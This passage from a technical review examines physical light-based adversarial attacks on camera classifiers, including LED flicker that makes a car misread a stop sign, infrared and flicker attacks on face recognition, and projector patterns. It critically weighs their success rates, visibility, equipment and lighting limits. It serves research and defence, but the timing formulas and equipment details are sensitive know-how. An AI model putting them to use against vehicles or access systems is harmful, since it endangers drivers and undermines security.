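They set no limit on the strength of the stripes, because they regard fast flicker as invisible by design. But the signal repeats once per picture, and the phone takes about 31 milliseconds (ms) to expose its 3,024 rows, so the repeat rate is about 33 Hz, which is below the fusion threshold. The fine stripes would blend together for a person, but the search does not prevent the first half of the signal from being brighter or redder than the second. That difference would repeat about 33 times a second and might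 be visible.

### Keeping the stripes still on a moving car's image

A car's software labels a traffic sign in many successive frames. If the label keeps changing, the software may detect a problem and hand control back to the driver. Guo and colleagues therefore designed GhostStripe to produce the same wrong label frame after frame, using LEDs aimed at the sign.

The stripes drift if the signal does not repeat exactly in time with the camera. With rows 30 µs apart, an error of 0.3 ms moves the pattern by 10 rows per frame, or 300 rows in a second at 30 frames per second. The sign also moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches. The classifier receives only the part of the image that contains the sign, so the attacker has to keep fitting the stripes to that part. If the sign starts at row N_up and covers N_sign rows, the signal must wait for

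(N_up − 1) × t_r

after the frame begins, and then last for

N_sign × t_r + tₑ

where t_r is the delay between rows. A laser rangefinder at the roadside measures the car's distance, from which GhostStripe calculates both row numbers.

GhostStripe has two versions. GhostStripe1 matches its flicker to the camera's frame rate and tracks the car, which keeps the stripes still on the sign in the camera's image. It can't detect when each frame begins, so the stripes appear at a random height and the attacker can't choose which wrong label the sign receives. GhostStripe2 makes a targeted attack possible by adding a sensor clamped to the power wire of the car's camera. The current in the wire spikes once per frame, and the sensor radios each spike to the LED controller. The attacker needs access to the car beforehand to install the sensor, perhaps with the help of a dishonest garage.

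The longer journal paper, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives fuller results and adds a software defence. In the main test, a car drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days. It carried the camera model specified in the reference design for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, set to an exposure of 1/1000 s. The classifier was a small network trained on German signs. GhostStripe2 was meant to make it classify the stop sign as "priority road", which tells a driver to go ahead. Figures are averages over runs unless noted.

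| Attack | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random coloured stripes | near 0% | near 0% |
| Computed stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1, white-box | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe1, black-box | 73.4% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2, set for one fixed car position | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% white-box, 82.4% black-box |

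The failure of the random stripes, a good control, shows that the computed design causes the errors. The second row uses stripes of the kind Sayles and colleagues computed, so the gain from that row to GhostStripe1 comes from timing and tracking. The black-box versions used only 5 to 10 stripes of equal height, which left few enough colour values to search by querying the classifier. They did nearly as well here but failed on many other pairs of sign and target.

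The headline success rates, 94% for GhostStripe1 and 97% for GhostStripe2, come from the best runs. GhostStripe1's white-box median was 96.8% and its mean was 81.5%, so most runs succeeded almost completely and a few did badly, probably because the stripes happened to settle at an ineffective height.

Distance affected GhostStripe2's success more than speed did, at least up to 30 km/h, the highest speed Guo and colleagues tested. The attack produced the target label in 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view at 32 m, and in more than 80% within 25 m. A distant sign covers fewer rows of the camera's image, which helps explain the difference. Given the camera's dimensions, a sign 0.75 m high (an assumed size) would cover about 300 rows at 10 m but only 94 at 32 m. With an exposure of 1/1000 s, the edge between two stripes smears over 33 rows, so the sign at 32 m has room for barely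 three distinct stripes. At 1/250 s, the smear is 133 rows, more than the sign's height at that distance. In a scale-model test at 1/250 s, the targeted attack failed at every distance.

Guo and colleagues argue that car cameras need exposures shorter than 1/500 s anyway, to avoid motion blur. That is reasonable by day, but strong daylight also overpowers the LEDs, and they advise attackers to avoid signs in direct sun. The LEDs stand out better at dusk, but a camera with automatic exposure may then lengthen its exposure time and smear the stripes. The attack is therefore best suited to moderate light. Signs with reflective sheeting were harder to attack in bright conditions, especially from a distance.

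The attack's success also depended on the sign's shape. With the car standing still 16 m away, GhostStripe1 caused the stop sign to be mislabeled in 89.8% of frames with white-box access and 81.9% with black-box access. For the triangular yield sign, the rates were 54.8% and 0%. Patterns computed for one classifier were less effective against another, and the drop was larger for GhostStripe2 than for GhostStripe1.

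Guo and colleagues recommend repeating GhostStripe's signal during the rest of each frame to avoid visible flashing at the frame rate. For the assumed sign at 10 m, one repeat lasts about 10 ms, so the light would flicker at about 100 Hz. That is just above their fusion threshold of 50 to 90 Hz but below the 200 Hz that Fang and colleagues use. The flicker is faster when the car is farther away because each repeat is shorter.

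Other attacks shine a pulsed laser straight into the camera. According to Guo and colleagues, one made a detector miss up to 75% of objects, and another put a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the image to change the colour the software recognised. Both require the attacker to keep the beam on a moving lens, whereas GhostStripe lights a stationary sign. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) uses pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures into one picture.

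### Flickering light on faces

Fang and colleagues used an ordinary 18-watt LED lamp that only switched on and off, producing dark bands in the camera's image. The height of each band, in rows, is the time the lamp stays off divided by the delay between rows. Bands wide enough to hide the eyes or mouth prevent the software from finding a face. Narrower bands leave the face detectable but add false edges to its features.

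In one experiment, three volunteers were photographed with a phone from 18 to 28 cm away. When the lamp flickered at 500 Hz, one face detector missed the face in 97.67% of the photographs, and two others missed it in all of them. The attack doesn't need slower flicker that people might see, because 500 Hz is well above even the 200 Hz limit for visible flicker.

Fang and colleagues call their attack on face recognition dodging, but they counted a success when the software matched photographs of two different people. At 1,250 Hz and the closest distance, this happened every time with all three recognisers. Both photographs in each pair were taken under the flickering lamp, so an attacker would have to control the light when the legitimate user enrolled as well as during the attack. The faces may have matched partly because the same stripes crossed both of them. The experiment doesn't show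 that an attacker could pass as someone who enrolled under normal light.

The 100% rates are weak evidence about faces in general, because three volunteers make only three pairs of people. The camera's 1/4000 s exposure also favoured the attack, since it was short enough for some rows to fall entirely within the lamp's dark phase. An exposure of 1/250 s would cover exactly two cycles of the 500 Hz flicker, and the bands would disappear. Fang and colleagues report that the attack still worked with daylight from a window, but they give no success rate for it.

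In *VLA* (2019), an earlier method, Shen and colleagues used a projector to alternate two frames on a face, one with the adversarial pattern and one that hides it. According to Fang and colleagues, the method relies on persistence of vision, the tendency to blend images that follow each other quickly, and assumes that this happens when frames change faster than 25 Hz.

Suppose the pattern raises one spot on the cheek to a brightness of 150 and the hiding frame lowers it to 90. A person sees roughly the average, 120, which can match the surrounding skin. A camera whose exposure fits inside one frame records 150 or 90, while a longer exposure blends the frames, much as the eye does. The method doesn't need a rolling shutter, although a camera with one may record part of each frame in the same picture.

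Fang and colleagues list a success rate above 85% for this attack on FaceNet with real faces. The attacker also needs to aim a projector at the face, which they consider hard to arrange. The 25 Hz limit seems too low, because the flicker fusion threshold is 50 to 90 Hz. Between those rates, a person could stop seeing two separate pictures and still notice that the light flickers.

### Near-infrared light

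Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nm, while typical camera sensors respond up to about 1,000 nm, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026). The red, green and blue filters over a colour camera's pixels all let some infrared through, so the camera records infrared as a visible colour, usually red, purple or magenta.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, used infrared light against face recognition. They fixed three 850 nm LEDs under the peak of a cap, pointing at the wearer's face. Their camera recorded the light as purple spots, which added almost three times as much blue as green. At full strength, the light stopped the software from finding a face in any frame of a five-second video.

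For impersonation, they modelled each spot as a soft-edged disc with a position, size and brightness, and searched for discs that would bring the wearer's face close enough to the victim's by FaceNet's distance measure. The wearer then adjusted the LEDs by hand, guided by a program that compared the real spots with the computed ones. All four attempts succeeded, but the same person made them all, and the four victims came from people whose faces were already fairly close to the wearer's by FaceNet's measure. In one case the final distance was 1.235, barely under the threshold of 1.242.

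The paper's claimed success rate of over 70% is for simulated spots and holds only for the most similar group of victims, where the search succeeded in 73% to 76% of cases. For the least similar group tested, it succeeded in 14% to 19%. Zhou and colleagues kept the physical tests small because they estimated that the LEDs put about 50% more power on each patch of skin than sunlight does. The wearer rested for five minutes after every minute of exposure.

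A later design sends the light into the lens instead. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a small laser into a pair of glasses. The beam makes rings and a bright spot in the camera's image, and the attacker varies its power to change the effect. Choosing the power blindly rarely worked, because on average only about 18 of 190 settings stopped FaceNet from recognising the wearer without hiding the face completely. The team therefore simulated the rings first to find promising settings, and they give an example of 80% success within 8 seconds.

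The two lasers selected in the paper have wavelengths of 685 nm and 785 nm. The 685 nm beam is visible by the paper's own figure of 700 nm for the limit of human vision, so only the 785 nm beam fits its description of invisible light.

Infrared-blocking filters have weakened this approach. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues thought the filters too expensive for ordinary cameras and unsuitable for surveillance cameras, which use infrared to see at night. Every laptop and phone they tried, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s, recorded their infrared LEDs. By 2024, Wang, Zhou and colleagues judged in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the spread of these filters had made infrared attacks on face recognition less practical. Fang and colleagues chose visible light partly for this reason.

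Cars may remain more exposed to infrared attacks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which attacks traffic-sign recognition, argues that infrared filters would add cost across a fleet and remove useful information, since infrared helps cameras detect lane markings. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* attacks sign classifiers with a persistence-of-vision display, which builds up a picture from rapidly changing infrared lights. This gives the attacker some of the spatial control that a plain LED lacks, but the attack still works only if the camera lets infrared through.

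## How well the attacks are hidden from people

Flicker and infrared light are hard to see on the object itself, but they leave coloured bands or purple spots in the recorded image. Someone looking at the object can therefore miss an attack that is obvious to someone looking at the image. A claim that people cannot notice an attack needs to specify who is looking, what they are looking at, and what they compare it with.

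### Three observers

A bystander at the scene sees the object directly, along with any projector or beam. A viewer, such as a guard watching a screen or an engineer reviewing files after an accident, sees only the recorded image. An automatic monitor is software that checks the image or the model's output for signs of an attack.

Kim and colleagues alter the light inside the camera, so a bystander sees nothing unusual on the object. Their claim that the change is "hardly perceptible" applies only to people looking at the captured image. A projected pattern lands on the object itself, so to stay hidden it must go unnoticed by both bystanders and people looking at the image.

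Someone facing a visible-light 3D scanner expects to see stripes. In the phase shifting attack, Li and colleagues hide their changes within those stripes, so a bystander would have to notice that some of them are out of place. But they measure the attack's size by the error in the reconstructed shape, which the bystander never sees. They also use weights to discourage changes near the centre of the face, based on an untested assumption about what people notice. Phase superposition is harder to hide, because it adds light from a second projector.

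Automatic detectors can miss attacks that a person would easily notice. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) shone coloured light on printed photographs of faces to make a liveness detector accept them as real people. Purple light worked best. A guard beside the camera would notice someone holding up a photograph under a purple lamp, but two programs built to detect adversarial images scored only 0.52 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cruder checks can do better. One of the two commercial systems tested often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before its liveness model had processed them.

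### What the scores leave out

In these papers, PSNR, SSIM and colour difference are averaged over the picture, so a small but obvious artefact may hardly affect them. Huang and Ling's comparison of SPAA with a search for a single lit square shows how misleading an average can be. The table gives the range over three classifiers. A lower colour difference and a higher SSIM mean a smaller change.

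| Attack | Colour difference | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA, weakest setting (d = 5) | 2.59 to 2.82 | 0.934 to 0.940 |
| SPAA, strongest setting (d = 11) | 4.39 to 4.79 | 0.835 to 0.846 |
| Two-step method | 2.69 to 2.82 | 0.943 to 0.949 |
| Lit square | 2.40 to 2.47 | 0.973 to 0.976 |

The lit square has the best scores, although Huang and Ling note that it leaves a strong square pattern in the photographs. They call it less stealthy than SPAA because it does worse than SPAA's weakest setting on two other measures, L2 and L∞. At d = 9 and d = 11, however, SPAA scores worse than the square on all four measures.

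The square takes up 41 × 41 of the pattern's 256 × 256 pixels, or 2.6%. If it changed the colour there by 40 units, an obvious change, and nothing else changed, the average over the lit area would be only about 1. The measured averages of about 2.4 may also include sensor noise, which makes two photographs of an unchanged scene differ slightly. The main paper gives no score for such a pair, so it is unclear how much of SPAA's 2.6 to 2.8 comes from the attack.

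A limit on the largest change at any pixel, usually called L∞, would catch a bright spot. Huang and Ling report a score with that name, as does *VIPA*, but their figures cannot be the largest change in the picture. In one row of *VIPA*'s results, SPAA has an L∞ of 3.28 and a PSNR of 37.50 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 3.4 grey levels, and the largest change can never be smaller than the root-mean-square change. The score is probably the largest of the three colour changes at each pixel, averaged over all pixels, so it would also miss local artefacts.

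Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *VIPA* retested SPAA at the same setting, d = 5, but with a different camera, objects and viewpoints. It measured colour differences of 1.70 and 1.76, about a third lower than those in Huang and Ling's paper.

CAPAA, by Li and colleagues, counts an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and keeps the colour difference within a set limit, and it reports how the success rate changes with that limit. This prevents an attack from looking better simply because its pattern is stronger. However, the limit applies to the camera's image, not to what a person at the scene sees.

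A score computed from one photograph leaves out much of what a bystander can see. Huang and Ling's photographs were 320 by 240 pixels, taken from about 1.5 m away. Assuming each covered a width of 50 cm, one pixel would span 1.6 mm, while a person with normal sight at the same distance can make out details of about 0.4 mm. A bystander can also move around, follow the beam back to the projector, and notice when the light comes on.

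For the phase attack, the camera's image is the right thing to measure, because the claim is about what someone viewing that image would notice. Kim and colleagues infer from average PSNR values above 30 dB that the differences are hardly noticeable, but these averages are a rough guide because they include both failed attacks with severe distortion and images that barely changed. For one picture of a butterfly, the PSNR was 29.86 dB when the attack targeted VGG16 and 37.33 dB when it targeted MobileNetV3. These values correspond to typical errors of 8.2 and 3.5 grey levels, so the same picture can need more than twice as much distortion for one classifier as for another.

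### The light that the baseline already includes

Gnanasambandam and colleagues compare the attacked object with the same object under a uniform projector light of 140 out of 255. Huang and Ling use a plain grey of 128, and *VIPA* also starts from plain grey. The scores therefore measure only what the pattern adds to a projector light that is already on.

There are good technical reasons to use the object under the projector's even light as the baseline for testing a classifier. Without that light, the projector could not darken any part of the object. Gnanasambandam and colleagues add that most classifiers cope with the extra brightness, and Huang and Ling use the grey light partly because their camera's images would otherwise be noisy. But a bystander who saw the object before the projector came on would compare the attacked object with how it looked then.

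The invented pixel used earlier to explain OPAD's limits shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its value was 0.20 in room light alone and 0.38 under the even projector light, a rise of 0.18, or 46 grey levels, before the attacker projects any pattern. If the pattern then changes the picture by a typical 5 levels, the PSNR against the lit baseline is about 34 dB. A change of 46 levels over the whole picture would give a PSNR of about 15 dB. SSIM falls only slightly for small, even changes in brightness, but this change nearly doubles the pixel's value. Measured against the unlit object, SSIM's brightness term alone would be about 0.82, lower than SPAA's worst SSIM score.

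The lit baseline is a fair test of what people would notice in places where they already expect a projector. *VIPA* presents its attack as a threat to spatial augmented reality, in which projectors put digital pictures on real objects. Visitors to such a room would take the even light for granted, so only the pattern could reveal the attack. An attacker could also leave the even light on for days until people stopped paying attention to it. Drivers would have no time to get used to the light on a stop sign that suddenly lit up.

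Hiding the projection may matter less when the people nearby have agreed to it. Huang and Ling suggest using their method to protect privacy by preventing unauthorised cameras from recognising a scene. People in the room might then accept a visible pattern that would expose a hostile attack.

### Conflicting verdicts on projected patterns

Gnanasambandam and colleagues say they cannot make OPAD unnoticeable. In a digital attack, the smallest change that fools the classifier depends on how far the image is from the decision boundary. In OPAD, it also depends on the projector, the surface, and the blur from diffraction and poor focus. If a surface responds weakly, the attacker has to use a stronger pattern. They describe the patterns that succeeded in their tests on a book as "not too strong but still visible".

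Other parts of the paper are more optimistic. The introduction lists imperceptibility among the difficulties of an optical attack and says that OPAD overcomes them, and a comparison with earlier work calls OPAD's changes "minimally perceptible". The answer "no" deserves more weight because it follows from the paper's analysis of the optics and agrees with its reported experimental results.

Huang and Ling put "stealthy" in the name of their attack, SPAA, but the measurements do not clearly justify describing it so differently from OPAD. Gnanasambandam and colleagues report average changes of 3.2 to 5.8 grey levels for four successful OPAD attacks. SPAA's weakest setting has an L2 score of 6.3 to 6.6. The size of this score suggests that it is the distance between the two colours at each pixel, averaged over the picture. If so, it amounts to roughly 3.6 to 3.8 levels in each colour channel,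 which is within OPAD's range.

If OPAD's figures are root-mean-square errors, they correspond to a PSNR of about 33 to 38 dB. Kim and colleagues' simulated phase attacks averaged a similar 33 to 35 dB. Yet the OPAD paper describes its attack as visible, while Kim and colleagues call theirs hardly noticeable. Both could be right, because blur that follows a picture's existing edges is easier to overlook than coloured blocks on a plain surface, but the PSNR scores aren't enough to tell whether they are.

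Researchers disagree about how noticeable light-based attacks are, and the two general assessments below don't distinguish bystanders from people viewing the camera's image. In their work on 3D faces, Li and colleagues dismiss earlier optical attacks as "too obvious to escape from human eyes". This criticism is fair for OPAD and the office-projector attacks on faces and toys, but they also apply it to Zhou and colleagues' infrared LEDs, which only someone viewing the camera's image would notice. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues instead describe light-based attacks as particularly stealthy because light is everywhere and often looks natural. They cite OPAD and SPAA as examples of work in this area.

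*VIPA* rates the stealthiness of projector attacks as low for the lit pixel, medium for OPAD, and high for SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA itself. The paper did not test OPAD, so the ranking does not come from a direct comparison. Bingyao Huang helped develop all three attacks rated high.

### Comparing the scores with human thresholds

By a common rule of thumb, the smallest colour difference that people can notice is about 1 unit on the CIEDE2000 scale, assuming two plain patches side by side in good light. SPAA is well above this threshold, averaging 2.6 to 2.8 units at its weakest setting and 4.4 to 4.8 at its strongest. VIPA averages about 1.6 units, which is much closer to the threshold but still above it.

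None of these projector attacks has an average difference below the usual threshold, but people may still not notice them. Their stealth depends on the texture of the surface and on the observer having nothing to compare it with. A busy surface hides small changes, and people rarely see the lit and unlit versions side by side. Some of the measured difference may also be sensor noise, which a bystander doesn't see. However, an average of 1.6 could include a more visible patch with a difference of 10.

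Contrast gives a similar result. Under good conditions, people can see broad stripes when the light varies by about 1%, and sometimes less. In an ordinary image file, the light from the screen rises roughly with the pixel value to the power of 2.2. A change of one level at mid-grey (128) therefore changes the light by

2.2 × 1/128 ≈ 1.7%

VIPA's PSNR of about 40 dB corresponds to a typical change of 2.6 levels, or about 4%. The phase attack's typical change is 5 levels, or about 9%. Changes of either size would be visible if they formed broad stripes on a plain wall. Fine or irregular patterns need considerably more contrast to be seen, and the phase attack's changes lie mostly along existing edges and textures. The phase attack would not show on a plain background, because blur does not change flat areas.

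How visible a pattern is also depends on the observer's distance. People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of their field of view. Gnanasambandam and colleagues often changed the pattern in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, using a projector 800 pixels wide. If we again assume that the projected picture is 50 cm wide, each block is 5 mm wide. Alternating light and dark blocks would repeat about 2.6 times per degree from 1.5 m away, close to the range where people see contrast best. From 15 m away, they would repeat about 26 times per degree and be very hard to make out. A pedestrian beside a sign might therefore see a pattern that a distant driver would miss, although the driver could still notice the glow.

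Making an attack more reliable can also make it easier to see. *VIPA* reports that its higher success rates do not come from stronger patterns, and its comparison with SPAA and CAPAA supports this. But in its viewpoint test, raising the number of camera positions from 1 to 18 increased the colour difference of untargeted attacks from 1.45 to 1.62 and lowered the PSNR from about 41.4 to 39.7 dB, which means the typical pixel error grew by about a fifth. The patterns were therefore slightly more visible, though the attacks succeeded much more often.

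### Studies that asked people

The main papers by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, Huang and Ling, Kim and colleagues, and Li and colleagues on 3D faces report no test in which people looked for the attack, and the main text of *VIPA* doesn't either. Their claims about visibility rest on scores, example photographs and the researchers' judgement.

Tests on viewers can measure how often people notice an attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports such a test for M-Attack-V2, a digital attack that alters image files to mislead vision-language models. Participants looked at 50 images in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8 levels.

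The participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for the changes, which makes the test stricter than everyday viewing. But the 42% means little without the share of clean images they wrongly called perturbed, because someone who labeled 42% of all the images as perturbed at random would get the same result.

In a second test, ten participants saw 40 images altered by four attacks, all with the same limit of 16 levels. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half, these percentages rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one. Still, the attacks differed greatly in visibility despite having the same limit.

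The phase attack's typical change of about 5 levels is small compared with a limit of 16 and looks like slight blur, so a viewer without the original photograph might well miss it. However, digital noise and optical blur look different, so the comparison with that limit is imperfect, and neither test measured whether bystanders would notice the attack.

In *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022), Hu, Shi and Tian argue that people in cities get used to coloured beams on street signs and have difficulty telling the projected beam from a natural one. This would make the attack visible but unsuspicious. They support this with example photographs in which the beam resembles ordinary coloured light. They also note that the attacker can place the projector far from the sign and switch it on only when needed. A short attack gives people less time to notice it, but a light that suddenly appears may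 draw their attention, so a test would have to include both effects.

The survey *Face De-Identification* finds a similar lack of measurement in physical attacks on face recognition. It reports that even for makeup, masks and bandages designed to look inconspicuous, the claim that they do so rests largely on qualitative argument. It calls for measures that reflect human perception and social norms, because a pattern's area or smoothness does not show how strange it would look in public. The survey describes lighting attacks, including those on Li and colleagues' scanner, as natural-looking, although a face covered in projected stripes looks natural only during a scan.

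Cao and colleagues asked whether it matters if people can see an attack. They surveyed 40 people working in industry, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The respondents saw example images from published attacks, with short descriptions and success rates. They judged how harmful each type of attack was and how easy it would be to carry out, and rated its visibility from 1 to 10.

The examples fell into two groups. Restricted attacks keep every pixel close to its original value, while unrestricted ones make larger changes, such as adding a patch or coloured light. Of the respondents, 78% considered unrestricted attacks more harmful and 98% considered them easier to carry out. AdvColor, the coloured-light attack by Cao and colleagues, was among the three types rated most harmful and the three rated most visible. The restricted attacks were rated least harmful and least visible.

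The respondents cared mainly about cost and convenience. All of them said that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening, and over 90% mentioned simple equipment and the ability to produce many attacks quickly. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. This fits one of Cao and colleagues' main arguments, that many door-access systems have no guard, so there may be nobody present to notice an attack.

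The survey does not show that visibility makes an attack more dangerous. The visible attacks in the examples were also the cheap and simple ones, which is probably why respondents worried about them. Cao and colleagues chose the examples, including their own attack. Some answers suggest misunderstandings, such as that optical attacks have to wait for suitable natural conditions, which is untrue of an attacker with a projector. The paper also reports that 96% rated AdvColor the easiest to carry out, but no whole number out of 40 people gives 96%, so some respondents may have skipped the question.

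The visibility ratings come from people who viewed pictures on a screen and knew that each one showed an attack. The ratings indicate which attacks alter a picture most noticeably, but not whether a guard at a door or a driver approaching a sign would notice anything. To test that for a projector attack, researchers would have to bring people to the scene without telling them what to expect, and include trials with the projector off and trials with it casting only uniform light.

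The table lists the evidence for the main claims. M-Attack-V2 is a digital attack, included for comparison.

| Attack | Observer | Baseline | Measure | Were people tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAD | Bystander and viewer | Object under even projector light, 140 of 255 | Average change of 3.2 to 5.8 grey levels in four examples | No test in the main paper, which calls the pattern visible |
| SPAA | Bystander and viewer | Object under grey projector light, 128 of 255 | Colour difference of 2.6 to 4.8, SSIM of 0.84 to 0.94 | No test in the main paper |
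| VIPA | Bystander and viewer | Object under plain grey projector light | Colour difference of about 1.6, PSNR of about 40 dB | No test in the main paper |
| Phase panel in the camera | Viewer | Image without phase modulation | Average PSNR of 33 to 35 dB, SSIM of about 0.96, in simulation | No test in the main paper |
| Altered scanner stripes | Person facing the scanner | Unattacked 3D scan | Error in the 3D shape | No test in the main paper |
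| Adversarial Color Projection | Bystander | Natural coloured light on a sign | Example photographs | The claim rests on the photographs |
| AdvColor | Guard, if there is one | None; respondents rated example images | Visibility ratings from 1 to 10 | Yes, 40 people gave opinions, but none saw the attack at the scene |
| M-Attack-V2 | Viewer | Unaltered images | Share of altered images identified: 42% with a limit of 16 levels | Yes, with images on their own |

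## Equipment and conditions the attacks need

Most of the published projector attacks used equipment found in many offices. The phase attacks used laboratory optics, and the attack on a moving car's sign recognition used electronics the researchers built. Cost is seldom the main obstacle. An attacker also needs fairly dim surroundings and, for most methods, a target that stays still. Some attacks require access to the inside of the camera.

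### What the experiments used

| Attack | Equipment | Preparation | Target and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAD | 3,600-lumen projector, consumer camera, laptop | Six photographs of each scene | Still objects, and a stop sign outdoors |
| SPAA | Consumer projector and camera, three graphics cards | 500 photographs in 3 minutes, then 6.5 minutes of training | Still objects about 1.5 m away |
| Phase panel in the camera (*Light Lies*) | Phase SLM, relay lenses, polariser, beam splitter, image sensor | An image of each object and a white-box search | Still objects 100 to 120 cm away |
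| False shapes in a 3D scanner | Industrial camera, home projectors, laptops | A 3D scan of the face and the projector's measured response | Ten people about 1.5 m away |
| Laser hologram | Laser, spatial light modulator, micromirror device | A test layout of laser points and the classifier's gradients | Real cameras, at unstated distances |
| Striped LED light on objects | Coloured LEDs, phone camera | Two photographs of each object | Everyday objects in room light |
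| GhostStripe | 30 colour LED units, microcontroller, roadside laser rangefinder; for targeted attacks, also a sensor on the car's camera cable | Camera specifications, the sign's size and height, and a copy of the model | Road signs 10 to 32 m from a moving car |

Both Gnanasambandam's team and Huang and Ling used ViewSonic projectors with a resolution of 800 by 600 pixels. This is low even for an office projector, but it was enough because lenses blur very fine patterns.

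SPAA used Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics cards, a consumer model released in 2017. Once the simulator was trained, computing patterns for 33 attacks took 34 seconds, and projecting and photographing them all took another 17. The whole process, including training, took about ten minutes. Searching for the best position and colour of a single lit square took one minute per attack and needed no training. This is quicker for a single attack, but in Huang and Ling's tests the square never produced the intended label.

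Testing every candidate on the real scene takes much longer. Huang and Ling took almost three photographs per second. At that rate, Kusakabe and colleagues' first search for a pattern to hide a locker, with 25,200 photographs, would take about two and a half hours. Their longest search, with 54,400, would take about five and a half hours. Nothing in the scene could move during that time, and the room light would have to stay the same.

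### Prices

As a rough guide, a small office projector costs a few hundred dollars, and a research phase SLM costs from several thousand to tens of thousands. Micromirror devices are cheaper than most phase panels. Ajile (2023), which makes controllers for them, offered one to MIT for $2,390. A USB connection, a trigger input, a software licence and a modification for near-infrared light brought the total to $5,130 before shipping and tax. This price is relevant to the micromirror part of the Penn State laser set-up, but not to a phase attack, because the device switches light on and off.

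A phase attack does not need the most capable panel. Kim and colleagues used 224 by 224 pixels, and their delays covered about a sixth of a full cycle. Thorlabs' *EXULUS-4K1* (2023) lists a research panel with 1920 by 1080 pixels that can delay red light by a full cycle. Meadowlark Optics, which made Kim and colleagues' panel, advertised a 512-by-512 model in *NEW E-series 512×512 LCoS SLM* (2017) for laboratories with limited budgets. So one of the cheaper panels would probably be good enough. The relay lenses, polariser and image sensor add to the cost, but a university optics laboratory may already have them.

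Guo and colleagues controlled GhostStripe's lights with an Arduino, a cheap microcontroller board popular with hobbyists. Getting the LEDs, rangefinder and radio link to work together fast enough to follow a car was harder, and it takes more engineering skill than connecting a projector to a laptop.

### The light budget

A projector has to compete with the light already falling on the object. Its rating in lumens is the total light it emits when it shows a white picture. Dividing this by the area of the picture gives the illuminance, in lux:

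E = Φ / A

where Φ is the light in lumens and A is the area in square metres. A 3,600-lumen projector that fills one square metre provides 3,600 lux. Office lighting provides roughly 500 lux and a bright overcast sky perhaps 10,000. Direct sunlight usually exceeds 100,000 lux, according to Guo and colleagues.

The table shows how much the projector can add in each case if the camera's exposure gives the surface a mid-grey value of 128 without the projector. Pixel values are assumed to be proportional to the light raised to the power of 1/2.2, the usual curve for image files.

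| Surrounding light | Projector's full output, as a share of that light | Rise in a mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Office, 500 lux | 720% | Saturates unless the camera shortens its exposure |
| Bright overcast sky, 10,000 lux | 36% | About 19 levels |
| Direct sun, 100,000 lux | 3.6% | About 2 levels |

Gnanasambandam and colleagues report the size of the change for four OPAD attacks, which altered the picture by 3.2 to 5.8 levels on average. In an office, the projector has more than enough light to make these changes. In direct sun, even its full output spread over a square metre would be too weak to make the smallest of them.

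The pattern can change brightness less than the table suggests, because the projector uses part of its output for the even base light. If the projector follows the same curve as an image file, a base input of 140 out of 255 produces about 27% of its full light, or 960 lux over a square metre. In direct sun, switching that light off at one point would darken the pixel by about half a level, and raising it to full power would brighten the pixel by about one and a half levels.

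Shrinking the picture until it just covers a stop sign 0.75 m high would raise the illuminance to 4,800 lux, but that still adds fewer than three levels in direct sun. The stop sign that Gnanasambandam and colleagues attacked outdoors was therefore probably in shade or weak daylight, unless the small sign classifier was much easier to fool than the general ones.

A laser can concentrate a little light into a very small area, so a few bright points can stand out in daylight where a projected picture would disappear. For example, a 5-milliwatt green laser, about as strong as a common pointer, emits only about 3 lumens. If all of that light reaches a single spot 3 mm across, the spot receives over 400,000 lux, four times as much as from direct sun. Ten spots of the same size sharing the light equally would receive about 40,000 lux each.

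### How distance, surface and exposure reduce contrast

A projector with a fixed lens spreads its light over a larger area as it moves away from the object. At five times the distance, the picture is five times as wide and high, so the illuminance falls to a twenty-fifth. The 3,600 lux in the example becomes 144, less than a third of ordinary office lighting. Light also spreads out when it hits the surface at a slant. At 60 degrees from the perpendicular, it covers twice the area and is half as strong.

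Moving the camera back makes fine parts of the pattern blend together in the image, as in the OPAD test with the camera zoomed out. It does not make the pattern fainter relative to daylight on the same matt surface, because the surface reflects both towards the camera in the same way.

Guo and colleagues also suggest that weaker attack light made GhostStripe less effective at long range. For a matt sign, the blending of the stripes seems the more likely cause, since the LEDs stayed beside the sign while the car moved. Their bench tests of lenses with focal lengths from 3.9 to 25 mm fit this explanation, because the attack weakened as the focal length became shorter, which makes the sign smaller in the picture. A car's telephoto camera is therefore more vulnerable to the attack than its wide-angle one.

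A darker matt surface reflects less light to the camera, but the ratio of projected light to daylight stays the same because the paint absorbs the same share of both. If a surface reflects 5% of the light instead of 50%, the pattern's signal is a tenth as strong, while the sensor's electronic noise stays the same.

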